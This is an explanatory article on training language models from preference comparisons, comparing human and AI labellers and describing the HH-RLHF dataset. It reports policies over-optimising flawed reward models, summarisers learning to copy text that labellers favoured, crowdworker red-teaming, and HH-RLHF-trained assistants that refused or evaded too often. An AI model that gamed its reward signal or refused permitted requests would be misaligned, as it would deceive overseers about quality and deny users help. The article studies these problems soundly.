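# Language models as preference labellers: how AI-labelled comparisons compare with human labels for training

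## How preference comparisons train a language model

A large language model first learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. This makes it good at continuing passages but not necessarily at answering questions well, so developers train it further. Much of this later training uses preference comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a preference label that marks one response as better. At first people gave all the labels, but since 2022 developers have also used AI labellers, which are language models prompted to pick the better response. Training on human labels is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When an AI labeller gives some or all of the labels, it is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

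Comparisons became the usual form of feedback for training because most people can say which of two answers they prefer, while few can write an ideal answer to every prompt, and raters are inconsistent when they have to give absolute scores. Comparisons still cost money. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, needed thousands of hours of labellers' time for a single task, summarising Reddit posts. This cost has led to interest in having a model do the labelling.

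### From examples to a reward model

InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, is a convenient example because *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) gives the size of each part of the training process. The process starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Forty contractors hired by OpenAI wrote such examples, and the training set for this stage held about 13,000 prompts.

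The fine-tuned model then produces two or more responses to the same prompt. The responses differ because the model draws each token at random from a probability distribution. A contractor reads the prompt and the responses and marks which response is better. OpenAI's contractors ranked several responses at a time, and a ranking of four contains six pairs. OpenAI used these labels, on about 33,000 prompts, to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. A reward model is usually a copy of a language model with a new final layer that outputs that number instead of token probabilities.

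The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model being trained, usually called the policy, writes responses to further prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's 31,000 prompts for this stage had no human labels, so the contractors' preferences affected the policy only through the reward model's scores.

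Fitting the reward model requires some link between scores and choices. The standard link is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the chance that a rater picks one response depends only on the gap between the two scores. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ for the better and the worse response. Then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

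and the loss on one comparison, the quantity that training makes small, is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model gives a score of 1.2 to the response the rater preferred and 0.4 to the other. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability of that preference is $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$, and the loss is $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$. If the rater had preferred the other response, the same scores would give a probability of 0.31 and a loss of 1.17, and training would push the scores toward each other and then reverse their order. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same losses, because the loss depends only on the gap. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out that Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings determining each player's estimated chance of winning.

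### Reinforcement learning and the penalty for drift

The obvious goal for the policy would be the highest average score. In practice developers subtract a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from (normally the fine-tuned one), and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. A larger $\beta$ penalises the policy more for drifting from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used $\beta = 0.1$ for news summaries. At that value, a response that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start loses $0.1 \times \log 10 = 0.23$ points of reward.

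The penalty is needed because the reward model is trained on a limited set of comparisons, mostly between responses from the starting model or closely related models. Its scores are unreliable for text that differs greatly from those responses. Reinforcement learning searches for high scores, so it would otherwise find responses that score high by mistake. The penalty also preserves variety, since without it the policy can settle on a single high-scoring way of answering.

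Stiennon and colleagues showed this failure directly by training a series of policies with progressively weaker penalties and having labellers compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, labellers liked them less, though the reward model predicted otherwise, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

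The penalty may do no more than limit how far the model moves from its starting point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes experiments in which a fixed "gold" reward model replaced the human raters, so the true score was always available. At a given distance from the starting model, the penalty raised the score from the fitted reward model but did not measurably raise the gold score. Stopping the training earlier might have worked just as well.

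How far a policy can safely move from its starting model depends on how many comparisons were used to train the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted divergence. They used up to 300,000 labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, so the result concerns the quantity of labels, not human judgement. Cheap AI labels make larger datasets affordable, but if the formula holds, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by at most about a tenth.

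### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the separate reward model is optional. Under the penalised objective above, the best policy gives each response the starting model's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels and $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ can replace the reward model's score. The method, called DPO, then trains the policy on the comparisons as a classification problem. Each update makes the better response more likely and the worse one less likely, and the update is larger when the policy has the pair in the wrong order.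 DPO still needs the same preference labels, although it removes the reinforcement learning loop.

### The step at which a model can replace the rater

Both routes contain one point at which somebody chooses between two responses, and an AI labeller can take over there without any change elsewhere. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write the substitution as a swap of one probability for another:

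$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{human}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) \;\longrightarrow\; \mathbb{P}_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

The two probabilities differ in kind as well as in value. The human one describes a population of raters, and a single label is one answer from one member of it. Which population matters: Ouyang and colleagues said plainly that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of their contractors and researchers, and not to human values at large. The AI probability belongs to one model with one prompt (how the labeller is prompted is a subject of its own), and the developer can often read it off directly. That makes soft labels possible, in which the label is a probability such as 0.7 for the first response and not a flat choice. For a soft label $p$ and a score gap $\Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$, the loss becomes

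$$-\,p \log \sigma(\Delta) \;-\; (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta).$$

With $p = 1$ this is the old loss, which keeps shrinking as the gap widens. With $p = 0.7$ the loss is smallest at a gap of 0.85, so a doubtful comparison trains the model towards only a modest difference in score. Christiano and colleagues used this formula before AI labelling, with $p = 0.5$ for pairs that a human rater called equally good.

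### A short history

Preference training began with human comparisons of video clips rather than text. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed contractors pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, from Atari games and simulated robots, and trained a reward model on their choices. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a pretrained language model. The work on summaries and InstructGPT followed. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, April 2022) then described an assistant that Anthropic had trained on human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness.

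In December 2022, Anthropic replaced human labels for harmlessness with AI labels. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) kept 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and added 182,831 for harmlessness, in which a language model chose the better response according to one of 16 written principles. The reward model and reinforcement learning steps stayed the same. Crowdworkers judged the resulting policies more harmless than Anthropic's earlier ones, but the improvement can't be attributed to the labels alone, because the new policies started reinforcement learning from a model already trained on self-corrected answers, while the earlier ones started from a plain pretrained model.

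Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared human and AI labels directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), first circulated in 2023. They trained policies on each kind of label for the same three tasks. Human evaluators rated the policies trained on AI labels about level with the others on two tasks and better on the third.

Developers no longer rely only on preference labels for this later training. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, and developers use the result as the reward. Liu and colleagues treat these checks as a complement to preference training, because no such checker exists for tone, helpfulness or most of what people mean by safety.

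### Matching, being correct, and training a better model

The claim that AI labels are "as good as" human ones can mean that they match the labels a person would give, that they are correct, or that training on them produces a better model.

Matching is the easiest to measure. The AI labeller judges comparisons that people have already labelled, and the agreement rate is the share on which both choose the same response. This rate should be compared with how often people agree with one another, because people disagree too. In the summary project of Stiennon and colleagues, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. An AI labeller with 75% agreement on such data would be doing about as well as a person.

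An AI label can match a human label and still be wrong. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to summarise using only human labels, and it learned to copy whole sentences, which made up 71% of its output on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. The labellers preferred these copies to summaries written by people, by 96% to 4% on Reddit and 84% to 16% on news. The researchers had wanted real summaries and concluded that the labellers had been judging something else, probably checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. The test was a reasonable one, since 26 of 30 sampled Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries were accurate. An AI labeller that agreed perfectly with these labellers would have reproduced the problem, and one that penalised copying would have had a low agreement rate.

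A reward model that matches human preferences more closely does not guarantee a better policy. In Google's summarisation experiment, the reward model trained on human labels picked the human-preferred summary in 79.3% of held-out comparisons, and the one trained on AI labels did so in 74.2%, but Lee and colleagues found that evaluators liked the two resulting policies equally. Part of the accuracy gap arose because the held-out labels came from the same pool as the human training labels, which favoured the model trained on them. Which policy counts as better also depends on who judges it. Ziegler and colleagues warned against using the people who supplied the training labels, since a good result then shows only that the policy has learned to please them.

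A labeller's agreement rate with people does not fully predict how well its labels train a model, partly because the rate counts every error equally, while random and systematic errors affect training differently. If 80% of careful raters would prefer the first response in a pair, a labeller that shares their preferences but answers at random one time in ten would choose it 77% of the time. The first response still wins, so the reward model learns the right order over many comparisons. A labeller that favours longer answers may agree with people just as often overall, but its errors are systematic, so the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write them. Anthropic saw a milder case when it trained its constitutional models for too long and they began adding lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most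 of their replies to hostile prompts.

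## How a language model is asked to choose between two responses

An AI labeller is usually a general-purpose model that has not been trained for labelling. It chooses the better response based on the prompt and, where the prompt is vague, on whatever preferences it learned in earlier training. Lee and colleagues published the short prompts they used in their comparison of human and AI labels. Their labeller was PaLM 2 Large, a Google model trained to follow instructions but not with reinforcement learning.

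### The parts of the prompt

The prompt has a preamble, some optional worked examples, the pair to be labelled, and an ending. Without examples, the version for summaries looks like this:

```
[preamble]
Text - [the Reddit post]
Summary 1 - [first summary]
Summary 2 - [second summary]
Preferred Summary=
```

The preamble sets the task, and Lee and colleagues wrote two for comparing summaries. The short one describes the model as an expert rater and instructs it to output 1 or 2 for the better summary. The long one resembles the instructions that human raters get. It has a paragraph each on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, with guidance on details (a summary that mixes up two people is inaccurate, and being understandable matters more than perfect grammar), and it ends with the same instruction.

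For harmlessness, the researchers reversed the question and asked which response was *most harmful*. A "2" means the second response is worse, so anyone copying the procedure has to flip these labels before training on them. Otherwise the reward model learns to give harmful responses high scores.

Each worked example is a comparison with the answer filled in. Including such examples in a prompt is called few-shot prompting. One example contains a post about the end of a four-year friendship, two summaries of the post, and the line "Preferred Summary=1". The researchers picked the examples by hand to cover a range of topics. Examples lengthen the prompts, which were limited to 4,096 tokens in this study.

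The best combination differed by task. For summaries it was the long preamble with no examples, for helpfulness the short preamble with no examples, and for harmlessness the short preamble with two examples. Each raised agreement with human raters by less than three percentage points over the plainest prompt.

The ending stops exactly where the answer belongs. A language model continues text, and after "Preferred Summary=" the likely continuations are "1" and "2".

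### From two tokens to a soft label

Before a model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so the labeller doesn't have to write anything. The developer reads the log-probabilities (the natural logarithms of the probabilities) of "1" and "2".

Suppose these are −0.5 and −1.6. Undoing the logarithms gives probabilities of 0.61 and 0.20. The missing 0.19 went to other tokens, perhaps a space or the start of a sentence. A softmax, which exponentiates the values and rescales them to sum to one, turns the two numbers into a soft label:

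$$p_1 = \frac{e^{-0.5}}{e^{-0.5}+e^{-1.6}} = \frac{0.607}{0.607+0.202} = 0.75, \qquad p_2 = 0.25$$

The rescaling hides how much probability the model gave to tokens other than "1" and "2". If those two had shared only 2%, the label could still have come out as 0.75 and 0.25, even though the model would rarely have answered with either number. This is a good reason to check the raw probabilities on a sample before labelling a whole dataset.

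Applying the Bradley–Terry model's function $\sigma$ to the difference between the log-probabilities gives the same 0.75, since $\sigma(1.1) = 0.75$. A reward model that fitted this label exactly would therefore score the two responses 1.1 apart. More confident labels produce larger reward gaps, so training on an overconfident labeller's labels makes the gaps too large.

A hard label records only the choice, as 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the other. Lee and colleagues used hard labels to measure agreement with people, but trained their reward models on soft labels, which were easy to obtain and carried more information. They also labelled every pair once in each order and averaged the results. If a response scores 0.75 in the first call and 0.65 in the second, its final label is 0.70. This method requires access to token probabilities, which not every commercial model offers.

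### Reasoning before the choice

A labeller can also write out its reasoning before choosing. Lee and colleagues did this in two steps. First, they replaced the prompt's ending with a request to consider the four criteria and explain which summary was better, followed by the word "Rationale:". The model wrote an explanation of up to 512 tokens, taking the most probable token each time (greedy decoding). Then they combined the original prompt, the explanation and the original ending, and read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as before. The explanations averaged 61 tokens, or a few sentences.

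These explanations aren't always right. In one case, the post came from someone worried about a girlfriend who hadn't started college yet. The labeller marked down a summary for claiming that she had graduated, when the summary mentioned her "lack of college graduation". A person auditing the labels can catch such a mistake in a written explanation, which is an advantage over a bare probability. If nobody checks, though, the label based on that mistake still goes into the dataset.

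Any single explanation is also only one of many that the model might have written. If $c$ stands for an explanation, the labeller's overall probability for the first response is

$$P(1) = \sum_{c} P(c)\, P(1 \mid c),$$

and one explanation gives one term of that sum. Sampling several and averaging the resulting probabilities ought to give a better estimate. Bai and colleagues found a small gain in accuracy from averaging five. At Google the same idea backfired. Averaging over 16 sampled explanations lowered agreement with human raters at every sampling temperature (a setting that makes the model's choice of tokens more random), from 78.0% with one greedy explanation to 72.8% at the highest temperature. Lee and colleagues suspected that the sampled explanations were simply worse. One of them credited a detail about a parasite diagnosis to the wrong summary.

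### Labelling by written principles

The procedure in *Constitutional AI* came first, and it uses a multiple-choice question. The prompt starts with several worked examples, then presents a new case in the same format: a conversation, a written principle for choosing, and the two responses as options (A) and (B). It ends with "The answer is:". The developer reads the log-probabilities of the two options and normalises them in the way just described. The worked examples probably mattered more here than in Google's prompts, because Anthropic's labeller was a pretrained model with no training in following instructions.

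Anthropic's researchers drew one of their 16 principles at random for each comparison. Most are instructions to choose the less harmful response, with different emphases. One describes the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say", and another concerns whether a response suits children and families. A few contain a warning against responses that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". Models trained for too long had become harsh and accusatory, so the researchers tried this kind of wording and thought it helped.

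Each comparison was labelled under only one of the sixteen principles, so each principle decided about 11,400 of the harmlessness comparisons. The reward model was then trained on all the labels together, which averaged across the principles, so an oddity in one principle's wording could distort only about a sixteenth of the data. Bai and colleagues reported that the mixture made the reward model notably more robust than a single principle did, but they gave no figure.

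A developer who wants different behaviour can edit a sentence and run the labelling again, whereas human labels would require new instructions and a new round of collection. The 16 sentences don't specify what "ethical" means in a given conversation, so the labeller has to interpret it. The researchers called their selection of principles ad hoc and thought a wider group of people should write them in future.

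### Soft, hard and clamped labels

Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones when the labeller answered directly, which they attributed to calibration. A labeller is calibrated if, among all the comparisons where it gives the first response a probability of 0.7, the first response is better about 70% of the time. Anthropic's largest labeller came reasonably close to this on comparisons that the researchers had ranked themselves. If its labels are calibrated, rounding them to 0 or 1 discards correct information. A pair labelled 0.55 then gets the same hard label as a pair labelled 0.99, and the reward model learns to separate the two responses just as sharply.

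Chain of thought made these probabilities less informative. An explanation usually ends by naming the better option, so the probability read off afterwards mostly repeats that choice. Bai and colleagues got values close to 0 or 1, even on difficult comparisons. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) later measured this effect in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. When OpenAI's GPT-4o chose between two responses directly, the spread of its judgement (the standard deviation, on a scale from 0 to 1) averaged 0.065 on one benchmark. When it wrote an explanation first, the average spread fell to 0.002.

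Anthropic's remedy was clamping, which replaces any probability outside a chosen range with the nearest end of the range. With limits of 40 and 60 percent, the 0.75 and 0.25 of the worked example become 0.60 and 0.40. The effect is easiest to see in the score gap that each label teaches the reward model:

| Labeller's probability | Gap with no clamping | Gap with 20–80% limits | Gap with 40–60% limits |
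|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| 0.98 | 3.89 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

A hard label has no target gap. Bai and colleagues found that clamping labels to between 20 and 80 percent improved results slightly, and that clamping them to between 40 and 60 percent improved results further. Without clamping, the trained models drifted towards more extreme responses. The researchers formed these impressions by reading outputs and published no measurements to support them.

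Since nearly all the chain-of-thought labels were at the extremes, 40–60 clamping must have turned nearly all of them into 0.6 or 0.4. These labels record which response the labeller chose but not how confident it was, so they are closer to hard labels with a limit on how much any one comparison can affect training than to soft labels. Lee and colleagues also used chain of thought but described no clamping. Averaging over both response orders may have made some extreme labels more moderate, because two confident answers that contradict each other average to about 0.5.

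Newer evidence suggests that developers shouldn't assume the token probabilities are calibrated. The 2026 paper *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* reports a test on 490 pairs in which they were far too confident. Where the probabilities averaged 0.98 for response A, it won only 61% of the time, and where they averaged 0.03, it won 31%. Clamping the probabilities to 40–60% would have been almost exactly right for the first group but less accurate for the second.

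Asking the model to state a probability in words worked better on the same pairs, with an average error of 0.12 against 0.27. Even so, when the model stated a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 that response A was better, A won less than half the time. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) also describes stated confidence as generally too high, and notes that calibration methods that adjust a single answer token's probability don't apply to judges that reason at length. A developer who wants soft labels from a current model should first check them against a sample with trusted labels.

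### Written verdicts, separate scores and votes

The simplest alternative is to let the labeller write its verdict and have a program find the choice in the text. This works with any model, including those whose token probabilities aren't available. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (Bao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an elaborate version built around Llama 2 chat models. The labeller first answers the user's prompt. It then receives the two responses and a single principle, to pick "the choice that does the best for humanity", criticises both responses using its own answer as a reference, and states a choice in a fixed format. Its own answer is meant to show what such a broad principle means for that prompt, but a mistake in the answer may carry over into the label.

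Sometimes no choice can be extracted from a labeller's written verdict. This happened in about a fifth of cases with the smallest labeller, which has 7 billion parameters, but in under half a percent with the 70-billion-parameter one. The 13-billion-parameter model failed on 0.3% of helpfulness comparisons but 13.4% of harmlessness ones. According to Bao and colleagues, one reason for such failures is that a labeller may not pick either response if it judges that both violate the principle. They discarded these cases, which is reasonable, but the discarded pairs aren't a random sample. The dataset probably loses some comparisons between two bad answers, where a harmlessness label would be most useful.

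A written verdict is also a hard label, so Bao and colleagues looked for the strength of the preference elsewhere. They measured how predictable the labeller found each response, using the average log-probability of its tokens, and took the absolute difference $m$ as a margin in the reward model's loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

A larger $m$ pushes the reward model to separate the two scores further. It's not clear why $m$ should reflect quality. Because $m$ is an absolute difference, a pair gets a wide margin even when the losing response was more predictable.

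Another option is to have the model score each response separately, say from 1 to 10, and prefer the one with the higher score. Scoring ten responses to one prompt takes ten calls, while comparing every pair takes 45. However, two responses can get the same score. Wang and colleagues found that, on a nine-point scale, GPT-4o's most probable score was the same for both responses in 17% of comparisons, and a small Llama model's was the same in 35%.

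Using the probabilities of all the scores can break these ties. Suppose one response has a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, while the other has a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 5. Taking only the most likely score gives both a 7, but their averages are 7.4 and 6.2. On the tied comparisons, choosing the response with the higher average was right about 70% of the time for both models. Across models, prompts and test categories, averaging beat the single most likely judgement in 92 of 120 cases. These results add to Anthropic's impressions in favour of soft readings.

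Lee and colleagues used the same average, $\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i)$, as a reward during reinforcement learning. This removes the need for comparisons and a reward model, but requires calling the labeller for every response the policy generates.

Any of these formats can be combined with voting. Bao and colleagues labelled each pair several times, with each response shown first half the time, then took the majority vote and discarded pairs where the margin was less than two votes. Repeated votes from one model cancel its random errors but not its systematic ones. Using several models would reduce systematic errors only to the extent that the models' biases differ.

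### Labelling in 2025 and 2026

Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to "(A)" and "(B)" is now the older method. In the more common method, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it, the model explains its reasoning and then selects an answer. A model used this way is often called a generative reward model. After a long chain of reasoning, its final choice is close to a hard label, a problem Anthropic encountered in 2022. A developer who wants a probability therefore has to sample the labeller repeatedly or ask it for a number.

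Lambert says AI labelling became reliable with GPT-4-class models, and considers Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 too unreliable for it. This is consistent with the unreadable verdicts from the smaller Llama 2 models. Researchers have also trained models specifically for judging, such as Prometheus and Auto-J, but few documented training recipes use them. Lambert sees little reason to train a separate judge unless the task depends on private information, because the leading general models already get extensive training in judgement, which their developers and customers need.

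Published recipes also differ in the training that follows labelling. Lambert lists Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, both from the research institute Ai2, and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 among those that use DPO. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron models using reinforcement learning with a mixture of human comparisons and model feedback. The largest companies publish much less about their methods.

The bigger change since late 2024 is the rubric, a list of criteria written for a single prompt. In Lambert's example, a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Five of the rubric's ten items are hard rules, such as listing exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period. The other five are looser principles about clarity and style. A labeller checks a response against each item, which is a narrower job than deciding which of two answers is better overall.

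Items can have different weights. In one scheme for science questions, a model uses a reference answer to write 7 to 20 items per question. Positive items add 1 to 5 points, and common mistakes subtract 1 or 2. If one response earns 5 and 4 points, and another earns 5 and 2 but loses 2 for a mistake, the first wins by 9 to 5. Developers mostly use such totals directly as rewards in reinforcement learning, without turning them into comparisons.

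Rubrics make the basis of a label much easier to inspect, but the label still depends on a model's judgement, because a model typically writes the criteria and sets the weights. Writing a rubric for every prompt also adds to the cost, so some developers start from a general rubric for each subject.

### What a label costs

Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an AI label cost less than a tenth as much as a human one. They used the price of GPT-4 at the time (not of their own labeller), which was 3 cents per thousand input tokens and 6 cents per thousand output tokens. A summary comparison took 830 tokens of prompt and 61 of explanation, and they counted two calls, one for each order. In dollars:

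$$2 \times \left(830 \times \frac{0.03}{1000} + 61 \times \frac{0.06}{1000}\right) = 0.057$$

An AI label cost about 6 cents. The estimate for a human label uses Google Cloud's price for classification work, about 11 cents per 50 words. A post and its two summaries averaged 304 words, which comes to 67 cents per label. For 92,000 comparisons, the size of the OpenAI summary dataset used in the study, AI labels would cost about $5,300 and human labels about $62,000.

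The estimate left out the cost of training human raters, the higher pay of experts, and the work of setting up the AI labelling. It also seems to understate the cost of the AI labels. The two-step procedure runs the prompt through the model again, with the explanation attached, to read the final probabilities. If the provider charged for those 891 tokens as new input, each AI label would cost about 11 cents, and a human label would cost six times as much instead of twelve.

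That correction hardly matters now because prices have fallen so much. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. The cost of answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5 to 10 times a year, while an earlier Epoch AI analysis put it at 40 times a year for matching GPT-4 on science questions.

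Even if the price fell only fivefold a year, a label that cost 6 cents in 2023 would cost about a twentieth of a cent by late 2026. This estimate is rough at best, because Roodman and Bye measured mathematics, science and games, not judging, and found that the price of a given level of performance falls more slowly over time, from about 75-fold a year at first to under fivefold two years later.

Lambert's figures for 2026 are less dramatic and probably closer to what developers pay. He estimates that an AI label costs less than 1 cent and a human label costs at least a dollar, sometimes more than ten. Developers have spent part of the saving on better AI labellers that write more. At 2023 prices, a label would have cost 29 cents if the labeller had reasoned for 2,000 tokens instead of 61.

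## The HH-RLHF comparisons: how they were collected and what they measure

Testing an AI labeller requires comparisons that people have already labelled, and many researchers use HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless"). Anthropic used these comparisons to train the assistant it described in April 2022, and later made them public.

### The workers and their conversations

Bai and colleagues collected the comparisons during live chats. A crowdworker wrote a message to a language model, usually one with 52 billion parameters, and saw two responses. The worker picked one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons, so many comparisons share a topic and a crowdworker.

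The workers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and Upwork, a site for hiring freelancers. Those on Mechanical Turk lived in the United States and held the site's "Masters" qualification. Early in the project, about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic came to rely on about 30 "select" workers, while a larger group mostly did red-teaming, or trying to provoke a model into behaving badly. In an anonymous survey of 28 select workers, about two-thirds were white and nobody was over 54.

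Anthropic picked its select workers by reading samples of their conversations, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. It had no correct labels to check their judgements against. The researchers tried having workers rate each other's conversations, but workers who raised difficult topics got lower agreement scores, so the scores didn't reliably show who was careful. The researchers also labelled about 320 comparisons themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of them, which affects every agreement rate measured on this set.

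The interface also let workers indicate how strong their preference was. Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, regardless of strength.

### Two tasks with opposite questions

In the helpfulness task, workers asked the model for help with anything that could be done in text and chose the more helpful and honest response. Anthropic's instructions gave the example of a cat owner who has just got a dog and wants the two to get along. A great response advises introducing the animals slowly, giving each a safe space, and consulting a professional if serious problems arise. A bad one offers similar advice but credits it to the assistant's son Cody, an expert on animals, which is dishonest because an AI assistant has no son.

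Bai and colleagues didn't expect workers to check many facts, and workers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. A reward model trained on the labels scored a fluent but inaccurate account of US presidential elections much higher than an admission of not knowing. Both responses were written by researchers and so differed from the reward model's training text, but one would expect this mistake from labels that rarely reflect fact-checking.

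In the harmlessness task, workers instead tried to make the assistant say harmful things and then marked the *more harmful* response. Anthropic let them decide what counted as harmful. In one mild example from the test data, the user asks for help cheating their way out of a drink-driving charge. In one response, the assistant says it cannot help anyone break traffic laws. In the other, it confusingly asks whether the user wants help understanding their life or help with cheating. The refusal is the preferred response in the dataset.

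Anthropic published each comparison as two texts, labelled "chosen" and "rejected". In the harmlessness files, workers marked the more harmful response and the unmarked one became "chosen", so that label means only that the other response seemed worse. Lee and colleagues' harmlessness prompt also asks for the more harmful response, so its answers need the same flip.

In the helpfulness task, conversations continued from the better response and tended to improve. In the red-teaming task, they continued from the worse one, so by the third or fourth turn an AI labeller may be comparing two responses from an assistant that has already been complying with a harmful request.

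Bai and colleagues collected the data in three rounds, with progressively better models writing the responses:

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Base: a model trained to imitate its own behaviour under a helpful-assistant prompt | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling: usually the best of 16 responses, as scored by a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
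| Online: RLHF policies, replaced about once a week | 22,000 | none |

The public HH-RLHF files contain 160,800 training comparisons and 8,552 test comparisons. Close to three-quarters are about helpfulness. The harmlessness data in these files come only from the base models.

Better responses are harder to tell apart, and Anthropic's final reward model predicted the workers' choices less accurately as the responses improved, from 74% of base comparisons to 70% of rejection-sampling comparisons and 67% of online ones. An AI labeller's agreement rate on HH-RLHF therefore depends partly on which of these subsets a researcher samples.

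### Evasive answers in the harmlessness labels

Policies trained on these labels refused too much. Some early ones recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure, and later ones gave stock replies such as "I can't answer that" to sensitive questions. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues attributed this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive answers to harmful requests, and said the reversed question may also have contributed.

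When workers pick the more harmful of two responses, they hardly ever pick a flat refusal, so the refusal is nearly always recorded as the preferred response. If the other response thoughtfully explains why the request is harmful, neither does any harm, and the question gives workers no reason to favour the explanation. A reward model trained on these comparisons therefore learns that refusing is safe, but it learns little about what makes one refusal better than another.

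Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wanted an assistant closer to what they called a "hostage negotiator", which explains its objection to a harmful request and perhaps tries to talk the user out of it. The data contained little of this behaviour after the first turn, because workers continued each conversation from the more harmful response. The researchers advised others to have workers choose the better response instead, although in early trials workers sometimes got confused when they had to provoke harm and pick the least harmful response at the same time.

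For *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic changed its instructions to the people who compared finished policies, telling them to prefer the more thoughtful of two equally harmless responses to the more evasive one. The human harmlessness labels used for training had been collected under the old instructions. The new instructions matched what the researchers wanted from the AI-labelled policies, and Bai and colleagues thought the change had probably lowered the scores of policies trained on the human labels. Policies trained on AI harmlessness labels beat those trained on human ones, but some of that advantage may come from the change in instructions rather than from better judgement in the AI labels.

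### Why it became the standard test, and what disagreement means

HH-RLHF was the first large public dataset of human preferences for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Researchers can use it to measure how often an AI labeller agrees with humans without collecting new human labels. The test is harder because the two goals conflict. A reward model trained on only one half of the data does much worse than chance on the other.

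Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* that more than 1,000 papers had cited the dataset's paper by 2024. They surveyed 100 of the most relevant and found that fewer than half were about safety. Most of the papers used the data as a general benchmark for training on human preferences or cited it as background. Researchers still train on the dataset. *PLC-DPO* (2026), a paper on learning from unreliable labels, uses both the original set and a version with better preferred responses.

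For *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), five researchers hand-coded 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF by the main human value involved. Seeking information for a particular purpose accounted for 37% of the texts and general knowledge for 31%, while justice and human or animal rights together made up 3%. An AI labeller could therefore label every comparison about justice badly without much effect on its overall rate of agreement with human labels.

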